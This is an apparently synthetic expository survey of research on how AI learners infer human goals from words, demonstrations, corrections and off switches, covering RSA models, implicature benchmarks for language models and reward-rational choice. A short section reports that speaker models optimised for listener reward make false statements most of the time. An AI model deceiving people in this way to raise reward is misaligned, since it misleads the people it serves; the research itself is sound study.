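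Suppose the learner collects two pink squares and a yellow circle, and the teacher's "Good job" rates 12. Then two thirds of a pink square's value plus one third of a yellow circle's value should be about 12. Each might be worth 12, or pink squares might be worth 18 and yellow circles nothing. Later remarks narrow down the possibilities, much as further choices do in inverse reinforcement learning.

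The equation goes wrong when a teacher leaves her judgement unsaid. "Pink circles" has a neutral mood, so the literal learner treats it as evidence that pink circles are worth nothing. But a teacher would hardly type that unless she wanted the learner to collect them. Sumers and colleagues therefore gave a second, "pragmatic" learner two extra rules, based on Grice's maxims of Quantity and Relation:

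- If a remark mentions a feature or an action without judging it, treat the remark as praise, with a rating of 15.
- If a remark leaves a feature out, that feature probably doesn't matter, so lower its value.

The second rule is stronger than its justification supports. A feature that doesn't matter should have a value near zero, but the program treats every unmentioned feature as if the teacher had rated it −30, the lowest possible rating. The researchers chose that figure after trying several. Neither rule depends on what else the teacher could have said, so the learner reaches some of the same conclusions as Gricean reasoning without doing that reasoning.

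Sumers and colleagues compared both learners with a small neural network trained to predict the teacher's rewards directly from her words and the learner's actions. Another 148 people then taught the three programs live. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the best possible score. The last column gives the scores when the programs learned only from descriptions, drawn from many teachers' lessons.

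| Learner | Recorded lessons | Live lessons | Descriptions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 | 40.6 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 | 53.2 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 | 58.2 |
| Human | – | 44.3 | – |

With two crude rules, the program did nearly as well as human learners, who had the further advantage of seeing their scores. The rules helped most with descriptions, where teachers leave the most unsaid. The neural network did about as well as the literal learner in live lessons, but it often misread descriptions of bad features, which were rare in its training data. It was trained on only 388 rounds of play, so this was not a strong test of what a network could do.

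### How far ahead the speaker looks

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, argue that a teacher's choice between describing a feature and saying what to do depends on how long the learner will have to act alone. In their setup, a guide advises a tourist who is picking mushrooms. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spots are worth +1, a solid cap 0 and stripes −1, so a spotted green mushroom is worth 3. Each patch contains three of the nine kinds, and the tourist takes one mushroom from each patch. The guide sees only the first patch and can give only one piece of advice.

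She chooses her words for the reward they will bring the tourist:

value of an utterance = (1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in later patches

The horizon, H, is the number of patches the tourist will visit. The guide in the model expects a literal listener. If the guide says to take a particular mushroom, the listener takes it if it is there and otherwise picks at random. If the guide says what a feature is worth, the listener assumes that the other features are worth nothing on average and makes a noisily rational choice with β = 3.

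Suppose the first patch holds a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). With these settings, four true or sensible things the guide might say have the following values:

| What she says | This patch | Average later patch | Value for 2 patches | Value for 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spots are worth +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
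| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| "Green is worth +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

If the tourist will visit only one patch, the speaker should give the instruction. If the tourist will visit two, she should mention the spots, which help now and later. If the tourist will visit four, she should talk about green, even though nothing in this patch is green. Across all 84 possible patches, Sumers and colleagues likewise found that instructions did better at short horizons and descriptions at long ones. Larger patches favour instructions, because a single feature is less likely to identify the best mushroom.

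### When a false statement is more useful

The guide could also say that spots are worth +2. This is false, but it would earn the tourist a reward of 0.99 instead of 0.77 in this patch, and 0.64 instead of 0.56 in an average later one. The tourist chooses noisily, so the exaggeration makes him more likely to take the spotted mushroom. The basic rational speech act model rules out false statements, but a speaker who cares only about reward can make them.

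*Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) had already simulated this conflict, using the same values for coloured shapes. A speaker designed only to give the listener true beliefs always told the truth, and the listener earned 0.54 points per choice. A speaker designed to maximise the reward from the listener's current choice told the truth only 36% of the time. This speaker's listener earned 1.28 points on the current choice but 0.52 in other situations, because a false belief that helps with one choice can mislead the listener in the next.

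The speaker became more truthful when she took more of the listener's possible situations into account. This was probably a side effect of having something true and very useful to say. A speaker who considers many situations talks about green mushrooms, and green really is worth +2, the highest value she can state. If she could talk only about spots, exaggerating would still be useful however many situations she considered.

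In a game where one object is correct and choosing any other earns nothing, a speaker who wants to inform the listener would say the same things as one who wants the listener to act well. Experiments like Frank and Goodman's therefore can't show which aim people have.

### Working backwards from the advice

A pragmatic learner can use the guide's formula in reverse, asking which reward functions would have led her to say what she did. It also has to work out how far ahead she was looking. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, the learner infers both at once:

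P(w, H | u) ∝ P(u | w, H) × P(w) × P(H)

Here u is the utterance and w the feature values. An instruction makes a short horizon more likely, so the learner concludes mainly that the named mushroom was the best in that patch. A description makes a long horizon more likely, so the learner expects the feature to matter elsewhere too.

To test this, Sumers and colleagues asked 99 people to act as guides. Each advised 28 tourists, who were visiting one, two or four patches. People mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to the others, as the model predicts. The researchers then gave all 2,772 pieces of advice to several learners and calculated what each would earn per choice in an average patch. A literal learner earned 0.79, and the pragmatic learner that inferred the horizon earned 0.94. A pragmatic learner that always assumed a horizon of one patch earned 0.83,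 and one that always assumed four earned 0.91.

The pragmatic learner's whole gain over the literal learner came from instructions. It earned 0.42 more on the 1,203 instructions and 0.07 less on the 1,569 descriptions. Part of the gain reflects a weak baseline. The literal learner chooses at random whenever the named mushroom is missing, so almost any inference about why the guide preferred that mushroom would help.

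The loss on descriptions occurs because the model of the guide gives no weight to truth. In the patch above, with β = 3 for the guide and a horizon of one, the model predicts that she will say spots are worth +2 nearly twice as often as +1, although +1 is true. A learner using this model can't take "+1" at face value, because the guide might equally have said it if the true value were +2. Sumers and colleagues found that the pragmatic learner considered +2 quite likely after hearing "+1". But the real guides almost always gave the true value, even when an exaggeration would have earned the tourist more, so the literal learner was right to believe them.

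In the object-collecting game, pragmatic rules helped most with descriptions, filling in what teachers had left out. In the mushroom study, however, the guides had already stated a feature and its exact value, and the inference weakened what they had said. Sumers and colleagues propose modeling the speaker as someone who values both truth and reward, which would let a learner trust the stated value and still draw conclusions about the rest.

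Advice also helped learners that went on to learn from experience. The researchers measured regret, the total reward a learner misses by not always making the best choice. After 25 choices, regret was 12.1 points without advice, 10.2 when the learner took the advice literally and 9.6 when it interpreted the advice pragmatically. Obedience is a problem here because 57% of the instructions named a mushroom that was not the best kind overall. An obedient learner told to take solid green mushrooms keeps taking them even after it has found that spotted green ones are probably worth more.

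### Naming a thing and giving a reason

One phrase often serves as both an instruction and a description. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who asks a booking assistant for "the JetBlue flight", which is expensive. From the choice alone, the assistant might conclude that she likes expensive flights. But she could have said "the expensive flight", and since she didn't, she more likely cares about the airline.

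Their model assumes that a speaker sometimes chooses words to identify the flight and sometimes to describe her taste:

P(u | θ) = α × P_action(u | θ) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | θ)

Here θ is the customer's reward function, and α is the weight on getting the right flight now, which the researchers set to 0.5. Pairs of people recruited through Mechanical Turk played a booking game, and the researchers tested the model on the 91 highest-scoring games. The model had to predict the customer's favourite among three new flights, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. The full model was right 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.8% when it used only the description and 52.8% when it used only the flight she had asked for.

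The small gain over description alone suggests that combining the two sources is hard. A customer who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may love JetBlue, or may only be distinguishing that flight from the other two. If the assistant had always known which kind of evidence to rely on, its accuracy would have reached 62.9%. Lin and colleagues also tried adding pragmatic reasoning to the part of the model that describes tastes, but this did not help, which fits the mushroom results.

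### Interpreting words together with actions

A speaker's actions can show what she means. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, give the example of someone who lays three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" She hasn't said how many, but she wants three of each.

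Their system, CLIPS, assumes that a person with a goal makes a plan for herself and her assistant, starts to carry out her part, and puts a short summary of the plan into words. For each possible goal, CLIPS calculates how likely she would be to act as she has, and uses a language model to estimate how likely she would be to phrase the plan that way. Bayes' rule combines these:

P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan)

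It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost to the pair, averaged over the goals it still considers possible.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have CLIPS update its beliefs only on what the human chose to do or say, not on the assistant's own actions. This is because an assistant that has stood still so far, and treats that as part of the human's plan, will conclude that her goal needs no help.

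They tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a person needs coloured keys to reach one of four gems. In one, the person asks for a red key when there are three. CLIPS picks the one that would open her way to the yellow gem, given where she has been heading. In another, she asks for one red key but needs two, and CLIPS fetches both. When it can't tell which of two red doors she means, it opens the one that leads to two of the gems she might want. The researchers compared its choices with those of 100 people and with simpler versions:

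| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Share of the right help options chosen |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 74% | 97% |
| Words only | 55% | 83% |
| Actions only | 31% | 40% |
| Literal instruction follower | – | 54% |
| People | 67% | 85% |

The words were more useful than the actions, but neither was enough alone. The gap is partly due to the test, since the researchers wrote the puzzles to include ambiguous requests, and a program played the human while the assistant helped. CLIPS also had only four goals to consider, so it could check every one. It can't ask a question when it is unsure, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list adding that ability as a next step.

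### Learning how a teacher refers to things

A learner without such context may still learn how its teacher chooses words. In *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in language-guided goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) simulated a teacher and a robot arm with three blocks: red plain, blue plain and blue striped. (Goal-conditioned learning trains one program to reach any of several goals on request.) Each goal was to put a particular pair together, and the teacher could name only one feature of each block. "Put plain next to blue" therefore fits all three goals, while "Put red next to striped" fits only one.

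The literal teacher picked any instruction that fitted the goal, while the pedagogic teacher used only instructions that fitted no other goal. The learner guessed the goal and restated it in its own words, and the teacher told it whether this matched what she had meant. The learner practised only after this feedback. After a mismatch, the "pragmatic" learner became less likely to use the same words for that goal again. Since it interpreted the teacher by working out how it would have expressed each goal itself, this also changed how it understood her.

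Both changes made learning faster, and combining them worked best. The literal learner kept misunderstanding at a steady rate, while the pragmatic learner with a pedagogic teacher eventually stopped. The pragmatic learner also coped with teachers who always preferred to mention colour, or always texture. It picked up the teacher's habit, which made her meaning clear, and learned almost as well as it did from the pedagogic teacher. The literal learner gained nothing from the habit.

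This method is more like I-SABL, which learned what a trainer's silence meant, than like Grice's reader of reference letters. The learner finds out by trial and error which words cause confusion, and needs the teacher to confirm or reject every guess. That is easy with three goals and 14 instructions, but the number of confirmations would presumably grow with the number of goals. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues did not test the method with people.

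### When teacher and learner see different things

All these methods assume that the two parties can talk about the same features. *Show or Tell?* removed that assumption in an earlier version of the object-collecting game, with 164 pairs of people. Half the conditions let the teacher see the learner's colours and shapes. In the others, she saw only how many points each object was worth. She taught either by typing messages or by playing the same round again while the learner watched. Average scores, out of a possible 186, were:

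| Teacher's view | Messages | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Values, colours and shapes | 100 | 98 |
| Values only | 59 | 105 |

People who played alone with no teacher also averaged 59, so messages from a teacher who couldn't see the colours and shapes apparently didn't help. She could say only things like "top left corner is the best", which was no use in the next round. A demonstration still worked because the learner could see the colours and shapes of the objects the teacher collected.

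Messages worked better than demonstrations when both players saw the same things. The most valuable objects were circles of one colour, pink for half the pairs and yellow for the rest. Learners who received messages from a teacher with the full view came to favour circles of that colour. Those who watched demonstrations favoured circles in general, because a good player picks up every circle she can reach and the learner can't tell which ones matter most.

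The teachers could also have made their demonstrations more pedagogic. Their own scores didn't count, so a teacher could have collected a single object to reveal its value, but most played as well as they could. In Ho and colleagues' tile experiment, by contrast, people took detours to show which colours were safe. The eight-second limit may have left teachers little time for anything similar.

*Show or Tell?* recommends starting with demonstrations and then correcting the details in words.

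## Language models and what users leave unsaid

Sumers and colleagues had to write a special rule so that their learner would take "Pink circles" as praise. The language models behind today's chatbots have no such rule and no explicit model of a speaker. They learn to predict text and then to follow instructions. Because people's writing is full of implicatures, the models may have learned to draw them anyway.

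A model could answer questions about implicatures correctly without comparing the speaker's words with what the speaker could have said instead. It could also make that comparison and still learn no more from a teacher than a literal learner would. Evidence for one of these abilities is therefore not evidence for the others.

### Right answers, and where they come from

Researchers first tested language models on implicatures with short, invented exchanges. In a 2023 test called LUDWIG, someone asks whether Marci is grumpy, someone else replies "He's as gentle as a lamb", and the model must say whether that means yes or no. People answer about 86% of such questions correctly. *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang et al., 2026) reports 83% for Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from 2025, so the test no longer separates models from people very well.

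*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, July 2026) presents a harder test. It contains 271 implicatures, each followed by a remark that withdraws or weakens it. For example, Bo offers to help, and Aya says she thinks Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, which implies that Bo could buy them. Aya then adds that Cai must have got around to it by now. An assistant needs to follow this kind of change whenever a user corrects an earlier request.

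The strongest models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, did as well as people at recognising that "some" implied "not all", and at working out unstated causes in newspaper articles. But on 50 implicatures from recorded conversations, models did little or no better than chance. They also did poorly at recognising withdrawals of an implicature in realistic conversations, even though any fall in the probability of the implied belief counted as success. Some items may be debatable, since the two linguists who checked the first batch agreed on whether an implicature was plausible only 85% of the time.

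In a control experiment, models often chose the right answer even when they weren't given the context or the speaker's remark. In terms of Bayes' rule, such an answer comes only from the prior, not the likelihood. The model guesses what is usually true, and would presumably give the same answer if the speaker had chosen different words.

### When more reasoning leads to a more literal reading

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often control how much they write. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied only the amount of reasoning to test how it affects implicatures. They told a model that a speaker had said "Some boys play" and asked whether it would conclude that the speaker believed that not all boys play.

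In 30 of 40 open models, more reasoning made at least one of two readings less common: "some" as "not all" and "or" as "not both". Four changed in the opposite direction. The table shows the change in percentage points from little or no reasoning to full reasoning, with accuracy on indirect replies for comparison.

| Model | "Some" read as "not all" | "Or" read as "not both" | Indirect replies |
|---|---|---|---|
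| Qwen3-8B | −28 | −36 | +7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51 | −47 | +3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −31 | −25 | +3 |
| GPT-5 | −21 | −19 | +6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21 | +11 | +3 |

None of the changes in the last column was statistically significant, nor was Claude's change for "or". Claude's results reversed when the models chose among three answers instead of saying yes or no. On another set of indirect replies, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points, so reasoning does not make models more literal in general.

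Kou and colleagues also cut the reasoning short and asked for an immediate answer. After 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), Qwen3-8B chose "not all" 37 points more often than with no reasoning. After 1,024 tokens, it did so 22 points less often. It tended to reach the implicature early and then drop it in favour of the logical meaning. But an early "not all" doesn't show that the model compared "some" with "all", because it may have just learned that "some" and "not all" often go together.

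Both readings are permissible, so the experiment measures a preference rather than an error rate. But the preference matters when a user tells a coding assistant that some of the tests need rewriting. An assistant that takes "some" to mean "at least one" might rewrite them all.

Results for "some" may not extend to other words. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that testing only "some" and "all" can make models look better than they are, because the strength of the inference varies between word pairs. In Kou and colleagues' experiment, reasoning made Qwen3-8B slightly more likely, and the smaller Qwen3-4B less likely, to infer "not excellent" from words like "good".

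### Training a model to consider what else was possible

If the content of the reasoning matters more than its length, it may help to train a model to reason about alternatives. This is the purpose of PragReST, the method that Park and colleagues published in June 2026. The model produces its own training material, in these steps:

1. It writes 6,000 short scenes, each with a question about what someone means and a reference answer. It then rates them and keeps the better half.
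2. It answers the questions with the help of a script, which tells it to work out what the speaker would probably have said if they had meant something else, and to compare that with their actual words.
3. It checks its answers against the reference answers. For Qwen3-14B, 2,816 passed.
4. It trains on the accepted reasoning and answers with the script removed, so that it learns to make the comparison without being told to.
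5. It practises on the questions again, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that it judges correct.

No person labels the training data. When Park and colleagues checked 100 of the model's judgements of answers, they agreed with 80.

Extra practice alone could explain a gain from this procedure. Park and colleagues therefore trained a matched version the same way, but its script contained instructions to consider the context and the speaker's purpose, with no mention of alternatives. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-14B.

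| Test | Before training | Matched version | PragReST | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks in short stories | 81.7 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Indirect yes-or-no replies | 82.7 | 84.3 | 86.5 | 86.2 |
| Phrases that stand for something else | 71.8 | 76.2 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Average | 78.7 | 81.7 | 84.2 | 84.2 |

PragReST raised the average by 5.5 points, while the matched version raised it by 3.0, so the step about alternatives accounts for the other 2.5. That estimate may be too high, because PragReST averaged 83.6 over three runs, which would cut its lead over the matched version's reported run to 1.9. On a fourth test, with open-ended answers, the two versions scored 8.14 and 8.07.

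The largest difference, 4.2 points, was on phrases that stand for something else, such as "blue jacket" for a sailor. It isn't obvious why asking what else the speaker could have said would help most with these phrases. The two scripts also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of reasoning about alternatives.

An analysis of the errors in short stories somewhat supports Park and colleagues' explanation. Errors from missing the speaker's purpose fell from 40 to 22, and overly literal readings fell from 30 to 15, while unsupported inferences did not decrease. The reductions tended to be larger where the written reasoning mentioned alternatives more often. But this analysis compares PragReST with the original model, which had neither the script nor the practice, so the matched version might show a similar pattern.

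Language models still have difficulty with uncooperative speakers. Park and colleagues also asked the models to judge which answers in courtroom cross-examinations harmed the witness's own side. The correlation between Qwen3-14B's judgements and people's was 0.05 before training and 0.06 afterwards.

### Letting a language model list the alternatives

The rational speech act model and its relatives need a researcher to list the alternatives, meaning the words a speaker could have used. Franke acknowledged that his 2011 model did not explain where alternatives come from. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (July 2026), Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke propose SAGE, a framework in which a language model generates and evaluates the alternatives and ordinary program code combines the results.

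One of their examples is "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die." Someone who meant an ordinary killing would have said "killed", so the longer phrase suggests that something unusual happened. SAGE prompts the language model for how a speaker would normally describe an ordinary situation and an unusual one. It rules out a situation if the model's description is simpler than the one the speaker used, then selects the most likely situation that remains.

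Across 15 stories, SAGE chose the expected situation about 80% of the time for both simple and roundabout phrases. The same language model, asked directly, was almost always right about the simple phrases and almost always wrong about the roundabout ones. It seems to have picked the more typical situation whatever the speaker said. The comparison with alternatives changed the answer, but a programmer had built that comparison into SAGE.

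The language model was better at proposing alternatives than at judging them. People rated its proposals as just as natural as descriptions the researchers had written. But in a game where players had to describe one scene so that a listener could tell it from others, the model often failed to identify when a description already fitted only the right scene. Its judgements of which phrase was simpler depended heavily on how the researchers worded the request.

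Another experiment used Grice's maxims explicitly. Betsy is asked how Alex's performance at a talent show went and replies only that Alex sang a song, which suggests that the performance was dull. SAGE first has the language model identify which maxim the reply breaks, then has it generate interpretations that would explain the breach. Compared with asking the model directly, this multiplied the odds of the intended answer by about 2.1.

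Much of that gain did not depend on the maxims. Without any maxims, SAGE still raised the odds by a factor of 1.75. When Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced the maxims with irrelevant statements, such as that the answer is relevant to building a house, the factor was 1.7. The language model also classified almost every reply as breaking almost every maxim. Most of the gain may have come from asking for several possible interpretations before choosing one.

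SAGE removes the need to write out a list of alternatives for every new conversation, but it doesn't settle which ones belong on it. In the game with three objects, adding the phrase "blue square" was enough to reverse the meaning of "blue". A language model could cause the same problem by proposing a natural phrase. The human ratings don't test for this, because they measure how natural each proposal is, not whether the whole set leads to the right inference.

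Most of the experiments used GPT-3.5, a model from 2023. In the experiment with the maxims, the improvement came mainly from GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, not the stronger GPT-4o. Newer models may therefore gain less from having the steps laid out.

### What a language model infers from people's choices

Users also reveal what they want by choosing between options, such as two drafts of an email. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested five models on inferring preferences from such choices. In each example, a person chose among sets of sweets, and the chosen set always included a particular sweet, X. The models compared 47 of these choices, two at a time, and judged which was stronger evidence that the person liked X.

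Choosing a sweet over two others suggests a stronger preference for it than taking it when nothing else is on offer. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking of the 47 choices correlated at 0.97 with people's, and at 0.87 when the items were electric shocks, which the person would want to avoid. This is good evidence that the model took account of the options a person had turned down, at least when the question listed them all.

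The models were much worse at predicting what people would choose. Liu and colleagues tested this with 9,831 choices people had made between pairs of gambles, where a perfectly rational person would take the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rational choices. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rational choices and 0.61 with people's choices. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to people's choices than its predictions for people had been.

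In the noisily rational choice model, GPT-4o acted as if β were higher than it should be. A learner that does this infers too much from a single choice. After seeing the woman at the counter take tea once, for example, it would be too sure that she prefers tea. The ranking task could not reveal this because it showed which choices GPT-4o treated as stronger evidence, but not how confident it was.

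People make the same assumption about one another, which is why GPT-4o could match their inferences so well yet fail to predict their choices. The five models date from 2024, and newer ones may predict people's choices better.

### Examples in a prompt

A user can teach a language model without training it, by putting a few examples in the prompt. Someone who wants product descriptions in a certain style might paste in three. If she chose them to show how much the style can vary, the model should stay within the range they cover. If she took the first three she found, the style probably varies more than they do.

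None of the experiments above tests whether a model makes this distinction. Kou and colleagues, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues, and Park and colleagues all asked models to interpret remarks, mostly between people in a story or conversation. The person choosing sweets in Liu and colleagues' test was not trying to teach anyone. Higher scores on these tests therefore don't show that a model would learn more from a teacher.

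The program synthesiser PraX provides more direct evidence that a neural network can benefit from a teacher's choices without reasoning about the teacher as it runs. But PraX was trained on well-chosen examples specifically to find regular expressions, so its success doesn't show what a general-purpose language model does with examples in a prompt.

Shafto and colleagues' experiment with widgets could be adapted to test whether a language model treats a user's examples as deliberately chosen. A researcher would give the model the same three examples twice, saying once that a user had picked them to teach the category and once that a computer had drawn them at random. A model that treats the user's examples as deliberate should generalise less widely in the first case. Only the stated source should change, because a model might generalise cautiously from any three examples, however they were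 chosen.

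## What the teacher could have chosen instead

A user who puts three examples in a prompt could have picked other examples, written an instruction, or waited for a bad answer and corrected it. The learners described so far mostly dealt with one kind of alternative at a time, such as other words, other routes or other responses to a dog. A home robot may get several kinds of feedback from the same person, and it needs a way to interpret them all.

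### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a single formula can cover most of them:

P(c | R, C) = exp(β × R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × R(ψ(c′)))

This is noisily rational choice with two additions, the choice set C and the grounding function ψ. C contains all the options the person had, and the sum runs over them. ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score a route across a room but not a sentence or the press of a button. The robot uses the probability of the person's choice as the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

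For each kind of feedback, a designer has to decide what the options were and what behaviour each one stands for:

| Feedback | The person's options | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two routes on display | The route she picks |
| Demonstration | Every route she could have shown | The route she shows |
| Correction | Every push she could have given the robot | The robot's route, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
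| Off switch | Pressing it or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot, or carrying on as planned |
| Praise or punishment | The two responses | The robot's own route for praise, the route she expected for punishment |
| Instruction | Every instruction she could have given | Any route that fits the instruction, all equally likely |

When its owner presses the off switch, an ordinary robot stops. A robot that uses the formula also reasons that she could have let it carry on, so its plan was probably bad by her standards, and it can avoid similar plans in future. It can infer this even if she isn't trying to tell it anything. In another of Jeon and colleagues' examples, a row of shoes by the door is evidence that someone likes them tidy, because someone must have lined them up.

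Jeon and colleagues describe the formula for instructions as equivalent to RSA. The structure is the same, but the logarithm in RSA rules out false words, while the score here is the expected reward itself, which allows them. Suppose that in the game with three objects, the right object is worth 1 point, the wrong ones are worth 0, and β = 1. A speaker who means the blue circle would then say "circle" 43% of the time, "blue" 26%, and each of the two false words 16%. A designer who wants truthful speakers has to remove false statements from the options.

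### The same button with different alternatives

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug on its way to the kitchen, and its owner switches it off. Either she wants to protect the rug or she doesn't want the robot in the kitchen at all, and the robot thinks these equally likely. In both cases, stopping is worth 0 points to her and carrying on is worth −2. She may also have been able to push the robot round the rug, which is worth 2 points if she only cares about the rug and −2 if she wants it out of the kitchen. With β = 1, the robot should conclude:

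| What she could do | What she did | She cares about the rug | She wants it out of the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch it off or do nothing | Switched it off | 50% | 50% |
| Switch it off, push it or do nothing | Switched it off | 13% | 87% |
| Switch it off, push it or do nothing | Pushed it round the rug | 89% | 11% |

If the teacher could not push the robot, both explanations predict that she would switch it off 88% of the time, so switching it off does not distinguish them. If she could push it, a teacher who cared only about the rug would switch it off 12% of the time, because pushing it would be better. A teacher who wanted the robot out of the kitchen would switch it off 79% of the time.

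Jeon and colleagues call the choice between kinds of feedback a meta-choice, and model it as a separate stage:

P(kind i | R) ∝ exp(β₀ × expected reward from using kind i)

The person first picks a kind of feedback and then an option within it. Each stage has its own β, since she may know that a push is the right response but be clumsy at pushing a heavy robot. The first choice is evidence about her goals only if she had several kinds of feedback to choose from. If the robot asked for a demonstration, the fact that she gave one rather than another kind of feedback is no evidence about her goals.

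Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot that had to reach a goal on a grid with lava, and a human who could correct it or switch it off. When every possible correction led through lava, the human usually switched the robot off, and a robot that considered the unused corrections became more certain that lava was bad. When a correction was the better response, the robot learned from the unused off switch that reaching the goal mattered. Considering the unused options helped more when the human was more reliable at choosing the best kind of feedback.

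The same reasoning did harm when the simulated human picked the kind of feedback at random but the robot assumed she had chosen carefully, so Jeon and colleagues advise dropping the assumption for people who choose poorly. A real person might also press the off switch just because it is within reach. Jeon and colleagues suggest the model could account for such differences in effort, but they did not test this with people.

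### Options the teacher never had

If the robot's owner was upstairs when she switched it off with her phone, she couldn't have pushed it. If the robot thinks she could have, it will be 87% sure that she wants it out of the kitchen, when it should be undecided. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied such errors in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed a cheaper one that contains more. A robot that thinks she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, if a machine doesn't know the coffee has run out when the woman takes tea, it will wrongly take her choice as evidence that she prefers tea to coffee.

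If the person chooses something that is not on the robot's list of options, the robot can detect that the list is wrong and switch to some safe behaviour. Other errors are harder to detect. Freedman and colleagues classify them by how the robot's list differs from the person's, and by whether the best option across both lists was really available to her. They simulated a human demonstrating a route across a grid with lava, with 24 cases in each class. Regret here is how much less reward a robot gets than one with the right list, so negative regret means the error helped.

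| Class | Did the person have the best option? | The robot's list | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out some of her options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds options she didn't have | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds options she didn't have | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Does both | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, because the error often didn't change what the robot did. The figures for A1 and A2 mirror each other because of a symmetry between the lists. If the person would make the same choice from either list, and each list is as likely to be hers as the robot's, then every case has an equally likely counterpart with the lists swapped. The robot gains in one case what it loses in the other, so the average regret is exactly zero. A robot that always errs in the same direction can't rely on these gains and losses cancelling.

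The worst case in B3 had a regret of 24.7. Freedman and colleagues explain such failures with an example in which a human had only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contained that route and several better ones, but not the one she rejected. Because she seemed to have picked the worst route available, the robot concluded that she wanted to take as long as possible and cross as much lava as possible, which was the opposite of the truth. This can't happen in B2 if the human had at least two options, because the robot's list then includes whatever she rejected.

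Freedman and colleagues suggest that a designer who is unsure should make the list too long rather than too short, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. But the peanut mistake comes from a list that is too long. An error in another of their simulations has the same cause. The human considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed that she had also considered one that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. This extra route led to a regret of 0.67. A long list helps when the designer overlooks something people can do, but not when people overlook some of their own options. How often each happens is unknown, because the simulations mostly used random lists.

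### Options that are nearly the same

Even a correct list of the teacher's options can mislead a robot if it counts near-copies as separate options. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) imagine someone who can walk round an obstacle on either side and has no preference. With one route on each side, a noisily rational model of her choice gives the left a probability of 50%. If we add two more routes on the right that hardly differ from the first, the probability of going left falls to 25%, although she still faces essentially the same decision.

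Movements vary continuously, so most routes have many near-copies, and some have more than others. This makes a robot learn too much from routes with few near-copies and too little from routes with many. Suppose a person prefers one side by 1 point, with β = 1, and the robot initially thinks she is equally likely to prefer either. With one route on each side, the robot becomes 73% sure of her preference after watching her once. With one route on the left and three on the right, if she goes left, the robot becomes 81% sure that she prefers the left, but if she goes right, it becomes only 63% sure that she prefers the right.

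Bobu and colleagues' correction divides the weight of each option by its total similarity to all the options:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × R(a)) / Σ s(a, a′)

The similarity s is highest when two routes are identical and falls towards zero as they diverge. If the three routes on the right are practically identical, they share the weight of a single route, which brings the probabilities back to 50% and 73%.

The correction predicted people's choices better in an online study. When there was one good route on each side of an obstacle, 47.5% of participants chose the left. Another 37 people saw three good routes on the right, and 41% of them chose the left. For this second group, the usual formula predicted 23% and the corrected one predicted 47.5%. The 41% result differed significantly from the usual formula's prediction but not from the corrected one's, though with so few people the study could have missed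 a small effect of the extra routes.

Twelve people then taught a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee in particular ways, such as without passing over a laptop. An arm can move in too many ways to list, so the robot compared each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. In the laptop task, with samples of 100 or fewer, the correction made the robot's conclusions depend less on which alternatives were sampled. But when the robot learned from all 12 people at once, the usual formula gave more consistent results. Nobody knew the participants' true reward functions, so the study couldn't show which method was more accurate.

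### Comparisons the rater did not choose

A comparison avoids these problems because there are only two options and the person sees both. Developers of language models use comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. They train the reward model using the formula for noisily rational choice between two options, known as the Bradley–Terry model.

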